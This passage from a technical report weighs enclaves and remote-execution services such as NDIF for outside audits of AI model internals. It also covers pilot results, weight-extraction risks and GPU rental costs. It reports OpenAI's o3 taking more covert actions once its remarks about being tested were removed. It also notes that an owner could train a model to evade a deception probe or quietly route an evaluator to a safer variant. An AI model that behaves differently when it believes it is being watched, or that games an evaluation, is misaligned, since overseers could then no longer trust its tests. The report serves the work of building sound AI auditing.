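1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
2. Both parties check the attestation report.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions.
4. Each party uploads its code and its secret assets.
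5. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from any hidden parts that the allow-list covers.
6. After both approve, the enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it.

The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because Gemini depends on proprietary functions, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones was too large a job for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this. As a result, some unreviewed Google code ran alongside the prompts that the system was supposed to hide from Google.

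Google also owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against the user. This assumption matters much more when the cloud provider is also the party the user wants to keep out. They acknowledge that relying on Google's attestation service requires more trust in Google. They also say that the source of the operating-system image is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds because they need Google's private signing keys.

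The pilot gave the evaluators weaker proof than it would have on another company's cloud with fully reviewed code, though none of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Google took less risk with its weights, which stayed on its own infrastructure.

AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. An evaluator could get the same kind of output from an ordinary commercial interface, though with less protection for the prompts. The published procedure doesn't include reading activations or repeatedly changing the code, so the pilot provides little evidence about how well the system would support interpretability research.

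### Whether people or computers are the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations more than the hardware does. This is plausible for their pilot, because running a finished model on a single GPU with a fixed set of prompts is close to the easiest job for confidential mode. Researchers who need eager mode or several linked servers could lose much more time to the hardware.

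However, their evidence for the comparison is thin. The 2026 report gives no figures for the time spent on contracts, code review or running the model. Its figure of less than 5% for the system's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. The 2024 report also cites a figure below 5% without measuring it. Mozilla's tests, described earlier, found larger losses with two other models on a similar Google machine.

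The 2024 team had planned to measure bureaucratic burden as the time each organisation took to get permission for the pilot, but their report doesn't give that time. The 28 minutes began only after everyone had agreed to take part and set up the servers.

The Dailymotion project suggests that some of the legal work is avoidable. According to Beers and Toner, the company didn't need an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the private data. But only Dailymotion had secrets to protect, and it could approve or refuse every question. In the Gemini pilot, both sides had secrets, and each needed assurance about the other's code.

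### What researchers have said about using these systems

The accounts of both pilots come from the people who built the system and the organisations that took part. OpenMined has good reason to present its software favourably, although it acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot did not protect any real secrets.

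Participants in the 2024 pilot said that the system showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without reading certificates. A simple icon would help most with the attestation check. It couldn't replace reading a new script, because a valid attestation doesn't show that the script is safe.

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, comes closer to user research. Between 2021 and 2023, the designer held interviews and workshops with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academic researchers. Even when the security worked, people struggled to interpret its guarantees, understand how the system would enforce their rules and manage the approvals. The designer responded with prototypes that let the parties discuss and vote on each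 request and follow its progress.

These findings support the view that approval is a serious obstacle, but the account omits the number of participants and how often each problem arose. The interviews also took place before the 2024 pilot, so they mostly reflect people's expectations of such systems rather than daily experience of working in a GPU enclave.

Neither pilot followed a researcher through a series of edits to the same experiment. A useful test would give several researchers the same interpretability project, with half working in an enclave and half on an ordinary server with an open model. Counting the edits each group completed in a week, and the experiments they abandoned while waiting for approval, would show how much the fixed software slows research.

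## Remote-execution services as an alternative

An enclave protects a model's weights from whoever operates the machine. If the model's owner is the operator, the weights don't need that protection, and a remote-execution service is a simpler alternative. The model stays on its owner's ordinary GPUs. The researcher sends a description of what to read or change inside the model, and the owner's servers run the experiment and return the results. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access and count it among the safeguards that would let companies offer outsiders more than text.

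A service can be very narrow. Apollo Research wants companies to give evaluators "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator switch on the steering a company already uses to make its model less aware of being tested. The company would not have to run any outside code. Editing a model's written reasoning could be another fixed option. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

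The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project led by Northeastern University, offers a broader service that runs experiments researchers design themselves on open models. Researchers write these experiments with NDIF's Python library, NNsight.

### One request from start to finish

*NNsight and NDIF* gives the example of a researcher who sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which can make the model answer "lie" where it would have answered "truth". In the original design, the request goes through these steps:

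1. NNsight loads an empty copy of the model on the researcher's laptop, with the names and shapes of the layers but no weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary PyTorch code that overwrite the three values, and marks the model's output with a "save" command.
3. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and shows where each one takes a value from the model or puts one back. It can check the shapes of the arrays at this stage without running the model.
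4. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in GPU memory.
5. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations between the model's own. If the model is split across several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph but holds only its own slice of the weights.
6. The laptop downloads the saved values. NDIF returns nothing else.

Several users can share one loaded model, because each graph changes only the values in its own run, not the stored weights. A graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use a result from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass.

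Sharing a loaded model saves a lot of time when the model is large. In tests on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, loading a private copy took longer as model size increased, while a remote request had a roughly constant communication delay. The remote service was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, newer versions run the researcher's code in a separate thread instead of building a graph. The thread pauses whenever it needs a value that the model has not computed yet. Remote requests now carry source code. Researchers can use ordinary loops and if-statements, and anything their code prints comes back as a log message. They can also group several runs into one session, which waits in the queue only once and passes values between runs without downloading them.

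This is more convenient for researchers, but it would probably make a closed model harder to protect. An owner could check a graph automatically because every step is a known operation. Free-form Python is much harder to check. *NNsight and NDIF* itself makes this criticism of Garçon, Anthropic's internal research tool, which runs arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user. A company that adopted the newer NNsight would need a strong sandbox around the researcher's code and would have to limit log messages as well as saved values.

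### What NDIF offers today

NDIF runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Around mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one server with eight H200s and six servers that each had four A40s, which are older and smaller GPUs. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm", so users probably had to wait for them to load. The H200 server could not hold both at once, since Llama 405B takes about 810 GB at 16 bits and R1 about 670 GB at 8 bits. Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other open models, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

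The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can install NNsight and the server software on their own machines.

These models are well behind the current frontier, and Kimi K3 would not fit on NDIF's largest server. With more money, NDIF could buy more servers and link them, which present hardware does not allow for an enclave.

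NDIF hosts no closed models. *NNsight and NDIF* argues that it is technically possible for companies to offer the same service without giving up their weights, and encourages them to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outsiders' access to the internals of closed models as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

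### Comparing the research tools

A service also needs software that can read a large model's activations quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested vLLM-Lens, its add-on for vLLM, against three alternatives on a single GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older open model, and recorded one layer's activations for every token.

| Tool | Time compared with vLLM-Lens | What the researcher can do | Main limitation |
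|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | Record or steer the residual stream | Few operations without writing an extension |
| PyTorch hooks with Hugging Face's Transformers library | 8.1 times as long | Almost anything that Python can express | Slow text generation |
| NNsight 0.6.3 with vLLM | 10.6 times as long | Read or change values throughout the model | Could not split a model by pipeline parallelism |
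| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as long | Apply custom functions to many parts of a model | Runs locally and supports only transformer language models |

These ratios mostly reflect how fast each tool generates text. When *NNsight and NDIF* compared NNsight with TransformerLens on a single pass through Llama 3.1 8B, both took about a third of a second. NNsight loaded the model in 6 seconds and TransformerLens in 21, probably because TransformerLens first converts the weights to a standard format. A researcher who needs one pass over a few prompts would therefore gain much less from vLLM-Lens than one who needs thousands of long answers.

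vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM in this test, although it turns off CUDA graphs. In Pour Demain and Tinfoil's test, it took 3.5 times as long as plain vLLM even without confidential mode. Large batches probably hid most of the launch delays in the developers' test.

The speed comparison is also out of date. vLLM-Lens's developers tried an unfinished version of NNsight that matched their tool on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, which probably includes the improvements from that unfinished version. The developers also complained that intervention graphs were hard to debug, which matters less now that NNsight has replaced them. vLLM Hook and OrigaMI can record activations while still using CUDA graphs, so vLLM-Lens may no longer be the fastest choice.

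vLLM-Lens's clearest advantage is on models that need several servers. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes. They used sixteen H100s in four servers. GLM-5 took under six minutes on twenty H100s in five servers. They could not get NNsight's vLLM version to run across servers because it ran out of memory.

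Its short list of operations is a drawback for researchers but could suit the owner of a closed model, because a request to record layer 40's activations or add a given vector contains no code for the owner to review.

### Which obstacles disappear

A service on ordinary GPUs avoids most of the hardware problems that confidential mode causes. Copies and kernel launches run at normal speed, and network cards can read GPU memory directly, so the model can span as many servers as the owner likes. The owner's engineers can use every profiler. Researchers can't use those profilers themselves, but they can ask an engineer to find out why an experiment is slow.

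Changing an experiment is also much faster with a remote-execution service. The model is already loaded and no measurement has to match, so a corrected script can run as soon as it reaches the front of the queue. In an enclave that needs a new image for every edit, the same correction could take an hour.

Remote execution avoids the 33 to 38% overhead that confidential mode added to vLLM-Lens, but hooks that require eager mode still make the model several times slower. Researchers can train small add-ons or probes through NNsight, but full fine-tuning would require a separate copy of the model.

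Downloading the results can be a worse bottleneck than the encrypted path inside an enclave. *NNsight and NDIF* tested a connection of about 60 MB/s. At that speed, it would take about four and a half hours to download the activations from all of GLM-5.1's layers for a million tokens, whereas the same data would take 1.6 minutes to leave a GPU in confidential mode. Downloading one layer's activations would take about three and a half minutes. As in an enclave, the remedy is to analyse the activations on the GPU and return only a score.

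NDIF's own tests show that editing activations on the server saves time. Petals, an older system for sharing large models, instead sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. It was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary inference but much slower when the experiment changed activations partway through.

### How permitted operations can reveal the weights

Keeping the weights on the owner's servers doesn't by itself keep them secret. NNsight users work with a copy of the parameters, which stops them from altering the shared model but isn't designed to hide the weights, since NDIF's models are public. A closed service would have to block users from reading the weights directly, and would need other protections as well.

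Many parts of a language model multiply a vector *x* by a weight matrix *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

A researcher who can set *x* and read *y* can easily recover the weights. Setting the first number in *x* to 1 and the others to 0 makes *y* equal to the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. The three-neuron example shows that NNsight lets researchers overwrite the input to such a matrix, and reading the output is one of its basic functions.

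For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the researcher would need 10,000 such vectors and receive 200 MB at two bytes per number, exactly the size of the matrix. Each operation looks like normal interpretability research, so checking operations one at a time would not reveal the theft.

The owner therefore has to limit how much data leaves the service. With a limit of 10 MB a day, stealing this one matrix would take 20 days, and a large model has many thousands of matrices. If the service returned only probe scores, each score could reveal about one weight, so a researcher allowed 10,000 scores a day would need 27 years to copy the matrix.

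Smaller secrets, such as a model's size and architecture, are harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can sometimes work these out from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. NNsight also gives researchers the names and shapes of all the layers before they send a request. An owner who wants to keep these details secret would need an interface that uses generic layer names and doesn't return whole activation vectors, because their length reveals the model's width.

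A service is easier to police than an enclave in one respect, because the owner can see and record every request. An engineer who notices thousands of strange input vectors can stop the researcher.

### What the researcher gives up

The same visibility is a problem for a researcher whose experiment is secret, because the owner can read the prompts, probes and results. The owner could, for example, learn from a deception probe what the evaluator considers a sign of deception, then train the next model to avoid triggering the probe.

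Leaks can also be accidental. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. They argue that contracts and promises not to keep logs can't fully prevent such leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) similarly concludes that current methods of outside evaluation are particularly weak at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

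The researcher also can't verify which model answered. The owner could send an evaluator's requests to a safer version, or connect the service to the wrong version by mistake. Companies have several versions to choose from, and Trask and colleagues mention one developer that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best.

A researcher could send the same prompts to the commercial product and compare the answers, which might expose a crude substitution. But answers from the same model can also differ, because the product may have extra instructions or filters and because of small rounding differences. The owner also controls both systems. Checking that the final activations produce the model's output would show only that the numbers are consistent, and a substitute model would pass the same check.

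An enclave gives better evidence because attested software can hash the weights it loads. Auditors can use the hash to check that the weights match the ones the owner named, but checking that customers get the same model would require attestation of the commercial service as well. McCann-Sayles and Verma therefore go a little too far when they say that auditors know they are testing the correct weights.

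How much these weaknesses matter depends on the work. Academic researchers who plan to publish their methods lose little by letting the owner see them. A regulator checking a company's safety claims should be much more reluctant to reveal its methods, because the company has a reason to influence the result.

### A standard interface inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes to combine the two approaches. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator reaches it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which returns measurements of the model's internals without revealing its parameters. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

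The table compares this hybrid with a service on ordinary GPUs and with an enclave that runs the researcher's own code.

| | Service on ordinary GPUs | Researcher's code in an enclave | Standard interface in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Whatever the owner can run | Limited by one server's GPU memory | Limited by one server's GPU memory |
| Changing an experiment | A new request | New approval, and sometimes a new image | A new request, if the interface supports the operation |
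| GPU profilers | Available to the owner | Mostly disabled | Mostly disabled |
| Can the owner see the experiment? | Yes | It sees the code it reviews, but not the prompts | No, if software checks the requests and results |
| Evidence of which weights ran | The owner's word | Attestation and a hash | Attestation and a hash |

Remote-execution services are attractive mainly because the measured software could stay the same while the experiments change. Both sides would approve the interface once, and later requests would be data, such as a layer number and a steering vector. NNsight's old intervention graphs might suit this approach better than its current free-form Python.

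The owner wants to check that results leaving through the controlled exit don't contain weights, but the evaluator may not want the owner to see the results at all. Software that both sides have approved could limit the size and type of the results without showing their contents to anyone. It would be worse than a person at noticing unusual patterns of requests, so the limits would have to be stricter.

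The paper calls the confidential-computing base "production-ready" but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. "Production-ready" is a fair description for running prompts on a model that fits on one server. Patched inference engines lose only a few percent of their speed. In the Gemini pilot, Google trusted an enclave with its model's weights and outside organisations trusted the same enclave with their secret prompts, although the pilot used a small model on one GPU.

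It is too optimistic for the evaluations the paper describes, because running in eager mode and copying recorded activations rely on the parts of the system that confidential mode slows most. The largest open models also need all the GPUs in the newest servers, where confidential mode was still unreliable in early 2026. Nobody has demonstrated linked enclaves for anything larger.

An interface could avoid some of these problems by offering a fixed set of operations that run on the GPU inside a CUDA graph, as OrigaMI does, and returning only small results. Whether the hardware is ready for this research therefore depends partly on the interface's design.

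Part of the interface has also already been built. Pour Demain has proposed a similar test harness, and its test with Tinfoil ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on access and outgoing data. This work did not include the expert routing and input gradients that the full harness would provide.

GLM-5.1 is an open model, so the test put no secret weights at risk. In a harder test, the testers would use a model whose weights they don't have and pay a separate team to steal as much as possible through the permitted requests. The amount that team recovered in a week would give model owners a much better idea of the danger than a speed measurement would.

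## Where researchers can rent confidential GPUs and what they cost

A test like that needs an enclave with several GPUs. Workshop Labs wrote in 2026 that two of the largest clouds, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, offered only single-GPU confidential machines, and this still seems to be true. In March 2026, Microsoft listed one family of confidential GPU machines, with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page on the price-tracking site CloudPrice, showed the same one-GPU machine in November. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed two types of confidential GPU machine in September, each with one GPU.

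Google's first type of confidential GPU machine has an H100 and has been generally available since July 2025. The second has an RTX Pro 6000 and left preview on August 7, 2026, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM* (2026). This second type uses AMD's older SEV, which encrypts memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering by the hypervisor.

Smaller specialists rent out eight-GPU enclaves. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* offers up to eight H200s or B300s, and Tinfoil offers up to eight H200s or B200s. The table shows prices per GPU-hour, as of November 2026 for Azure and Phala and as of June for Google's surcharge.

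| Provider and GPU | GPUs per enclave | Location | Terms | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, H100 | 1 | Four regions, at least three of them in the US | Pay as you go | $6.98 to $8.90 |
| Google, H100 | 1 | Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands | Spot, or flex-start for up to seven days | Normal price plus about $0.44 (spot) or $0.51 (flex-start) |
| Google, RTX Pro 6000 | 1 | 36 zones in the US, Europe and Asia | On demand, spot, flex-start or reserved | Normal price plus a surcharge and a licence fee |
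| Phala, H100 | 1 to 2 | Western US | 24-hour minimum, or reserved | $3.08, or $2.38 reserved |
| Phala, H200 | 1 to 8 | Western US and India | 24-hour minimum, or reserved | $5.50, or $4.40 reserved |
| Phala, B300 | 1 to 8 | Eastern and western US | 30-day minimum, or reserved | $8.50, or $8.20 reserved |
| Tinfoil, H200 or B200 | 1 or 8 | Not specified | On request | Billed by the hour |

Google's terms for the confidential H100 are awkward for research. Google can take back a spot machine at any time, which would erase the model from memory and force a new attestation. Flex-start machines start when capacity is free and run for a fixed period of up to seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. Customers can't reserve either type in advance, so an evaluator with a fixed week of access to a model may not get a machine that week.

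One H100 is enough for a small model. The Gemini pilot that Trask and colleagues describe used Google's machine. Connecting several of these machines would not help much with a large model. Google doesn't support clusters of confidential GPU machines, and Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s on data transfer between confidential single-GPU machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones.

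Tinfoil offers either one GPU or eight, which matches NVIDIA's rule that an enclave can link Hopper GPUs by NVLink only if it uses all the GPUs in a server. A researcher whose model needs two H200s may therefore have to rent eight, which at Phala's price costs $44 an hour instead of $11. Phala advertises any number from one to eight, so a customer who wants two or four H200s in one enclave should ask how they are connected.

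### The premium for confidential mode

Azure offers the closest comparison because it sells nearly the same machine with and without confidential mode. CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* listed the ordinary version at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region in May 2026, the same price as the confidential version in November. However, the confidential version lacks Azure's accelerated networking and handles at most 30,000 disk operations per second, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary one.

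Google's on-demand surcharge for a confidential H100 with its processors and memory comes to $1.10 an hour, based on the rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. The ordinary machine cost $8,076 a month in May, or about $11.06 an hour, according to the price tracker CloudOptimo, so the surcharge is about 10%. However, Google doesn't sell the confidential H100 on demand. Its flex-start surcharge is 47% of the on-demand surcharge. If the machine's own flex-start price is also 47% of its on-demand price, a confidential H100 costs about $5.70 an hour on flex-start.

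For larger machines, the best comparison is with other companies' ordinary GPUs. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA H200 GPUs from $3.59/hr* gives the low end of H200 prices in June. In July, Verda charged $6.44 an hour for an H200 and $11.69 for a B300 in its clusters. Phala's confidential H200 falls between the two H200 prices, and its confidential B300 is cheaper than Verda's ordinary one. These companies sell different networks, support and contract terms, so we can't isolate the price of confidentiality from these figures, but it appears small compared with the price differences between sellers.

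Prices have also changed quickly. Phala's *GPU TEE* page listed H200s at $2.56 to $2.66 in October 2025, about half the on-demand price thirteen months later. A budget for next year's project based on this year's prices could be badly wrong.

### Calculating the cost of a project

The cost of an experiment depends on the price, the slowdown and the time the GPUs spend waiting:

cost = *p* × *n* × (*t* / (1 − *L*) + *i*)

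Here *p* is the price per GPU-hour, *n* is the number of GPUs, and *t* is the number of hours the computation would take at normal speed. *L* is the fraction of throughput lost, and *i* is the number of hours the researcher pays for while the model loads or reviewers read new code.

Suppose a researcher rents eight H200s from Phala at $5.50 an hour each, or $44 an hour in total, to study GLM-5.1's activations for a week. The experiments would take 24 hours on an ordinary server using CUDA graphs. The researcher changes the code 20 times, and each change leaves the GPUs idle for an hour. That hour is roughly the earlier estimate for approving an edit and reloading Kimi K3, so it is slightly high for GLM-5.1, which is smaller.

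The example uses NVIDIA's average loss of 3.9% for a patched engine that records activations inside CUDA graphs. For eager mode, it uses the Pour Demain and Tinfoil test, in which a confidential run with vLLM-Lens took 4.9 times as long as ordinary inference, a throughput loss of about 80%. The last row assumes that reviewers answer the next morning, so the researcher makes only five changes and waits 16 hours for each.

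| Method | Computing | Waiting | Cost of computing | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched engine, one-hour waits | 25 hours | 20 hours | $1,100 | $880 | $1,980 |
| Eager mode, one-hour waits | 118 hours | 20 hours | $5,190 | $880 | $6,070 |
| Patched engine, overnight waits | 25 hours | 80 hours | $1,100 | $3,520 | $4,620 |

On the patched engine, confidential mode adds only one hour ($44) to the computation. In eager mode, the slowdown becomes the largest cost. Eager mode alone adds about 60 hours ($2,640), which it would also add on an ordinary server, and confidential mode adds about 34 more ($1,500). A tool that keeps CUDA graphs would therefore save this researcher far more than a cheaper provider could.

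With slow approvals, waiting costs three times as much as computing. With both eager mode and overnight approvals, the work would take 198 hours, more than a week. The researcher can avoid much of the waiting by keeping a long, already approved job ready to run while the reviewers read the next script. This works better if the owner approves scripts inside a running image, because a new image would interrupt the job.

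The totals also apply only if the researcher pays for just the hours in the table. Someone who works ordinary days but keeps the machine all week pays $7,392 whichever method they use. The patched engine then leaves 123 hours for more experiments, compared with 30 in eager mode.

Both loss figures are uncertain for this workload. Recording activations would increase NVIDIA's 3.9%, and large batches would probably reduce the factor of 4.9.

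### Minimum terms and resource limits

For the largest models, the minimum rental can matter more than the hourly price. Kimi K3 needs eight B300s, which together cost $68 an hour at Phala. A week at that rate would cost $11,424, but Phala's 30-day minimum raises the bill to $48,960. Verda's ordinary B300s have a higher hourly price but no minimum, so a week with eight of them would cost $15,711. An evaluator who needs K3 in an enclave for one week might do better to share the month with other teams. They would have to take turns, because K3 needs the whole server and can't run in one of Blackwell's smaller partitions.

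Tinfoil allows at most 512 GB of main memory, according to its configuration guide. GLM-5.1's eight-bit weights take up 750 GB, so a researcher can't keep a full second copy of that model in main memory to speed up restarts. The measured configuration includes the number of GPUs and the amount of memory, so changing either changes the measurement.

Tinfoil's *Resource limits & quotas* caps the storage for a customer's volumes at 32 GB, 512 GB or 2 TB, depending mainly on how much the customer has spent so far. The 32 GB limit would hold one layer of GLM-5.1's activations for about 2.6 million tokens, and the 2 TB limit would hold every layer's activations for about two million tokens. Customers can't use local solid-state disks on Google's confidential H100 machine, so they must store data on network disks.

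Tinfoil asks customers to contact it before it enables GPUs for their organisation. Its *Verifiably Private AI* says the company hosts open models and customers' own models, but not closed ones such as GPT-5 or Claude. The developer of a closed model could presumably host it there as a customer, but an evaluator can't rent a closed model from Tinfoil.

### Setting up and maintaining the machine

A rented confidential machine may still need several hours of preparation. Under Google's instructions, the customer has to install NVIDIA's open driver, version 580 or later, turn on the Linux kernel's encryption functions for the driver, enable a persistence setting that establishes the encrypted session with the GPU, and then reboot the machine. A customer can't convert an existing ordinary machine into a confidential one, so work that began on an ordinary machine has to move to a new confidential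 machine.

The customer also has to log in remotely to follow these instructions, which a locked research image doesn't allow, so someone has to build the driver and settings into the image before the model's owner approves it. Phala and Tinfoil do more of this work for the customer. Phala's price includes the confidential VM and the GPU's confidential mode, and Tinfoil accepts an ordinary Docker container, a common format for packaged software.

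Owning the server avoids rental deadlines but adds work below the level of the VM. The owner has to enable confidential computing in the server's firmware, install a compatible host kernel, assign the GPUs and keep all the versions compatible. Yin and Wang ran their B300 server with an Intel-specific build of the Linux kernel. To use one GPU at a time, they had to disable NVLink, because otherwise a link check failed and CUDA would not start. The version of vLLM they had used on their other Blackwell machine did not run on the B300.

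A wrong setting can also reduce speed without causing an error. When Chrapek and colleagues ran language models inside enclaves on Intel processors, a firmware option that divides each processor's memory into regions raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. The effect should be smaller for a model that runs on GPUs, because it depends less on main memory, but an owner still has to test the whole machine.

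Confidential systems also need regular maintenance. Google's release notes list vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and one affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April 2026. In summer 2025, attestation stopped working on two versions of Linux. That October, a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP's attestation reports, which could break the software customers use to check them. Cloud providers install firmware fixes for their customers, but owners of private servers have to install their own.

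Staff time can easily cost more than the rent. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, two weeks of set-up cost $8,000, slightly more than a week's rent for eight H200s. This favours a provider that has already configured the machine if the project is short, though buying may be cheaper for a long one. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2025, enough to rent one for about 4,300 hours at Azure's lowest price, or six months of continuous use. Buying would take longer to break even after adding the server, electricity and staff, or if the alternative were a cheaper rental such as Phala's, where 4,300 hours at $3.08 an hour would cost about $13,200.

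Set-up failures are especially damaging when researchers have access for only a short time, as Yin and Wang did. At Phala's current price, each day spent fixing a bug on eight B300s would cost $1,632.

### Free and cheaper access

Public price lists offer little help to academic or public-interest researchers. Phala advertises volume and enterprise quotes but no academic rate, and Google's table of confidential surcharges doesn't list one either. NDIF's service is free to eligible researchers but doesn't use enclaves.

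The model's developer could pay instead. Under Trask and colleagues' procedure, this would not expose the evaluator's prompts. But the developer could switch the enclave off, so an evaluator would want the developer to agree not to end an unfavourable test early.

An enclave without a GPU is a cheaper option for small models. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B in confidential VMs on Intel processors and compared the cost with a confidential H100. For one short request at a time, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token because most of its capacity went unused. At 128 simultaneous requests the costs were equal, and longer prompts also made the GPU relatively cheaper. A researcher could use a CPU-only enclave to rehearse the approval process or test a small model's behaviour. It would be too slow for a large model, since even Llama 2 70B took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two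 processors.
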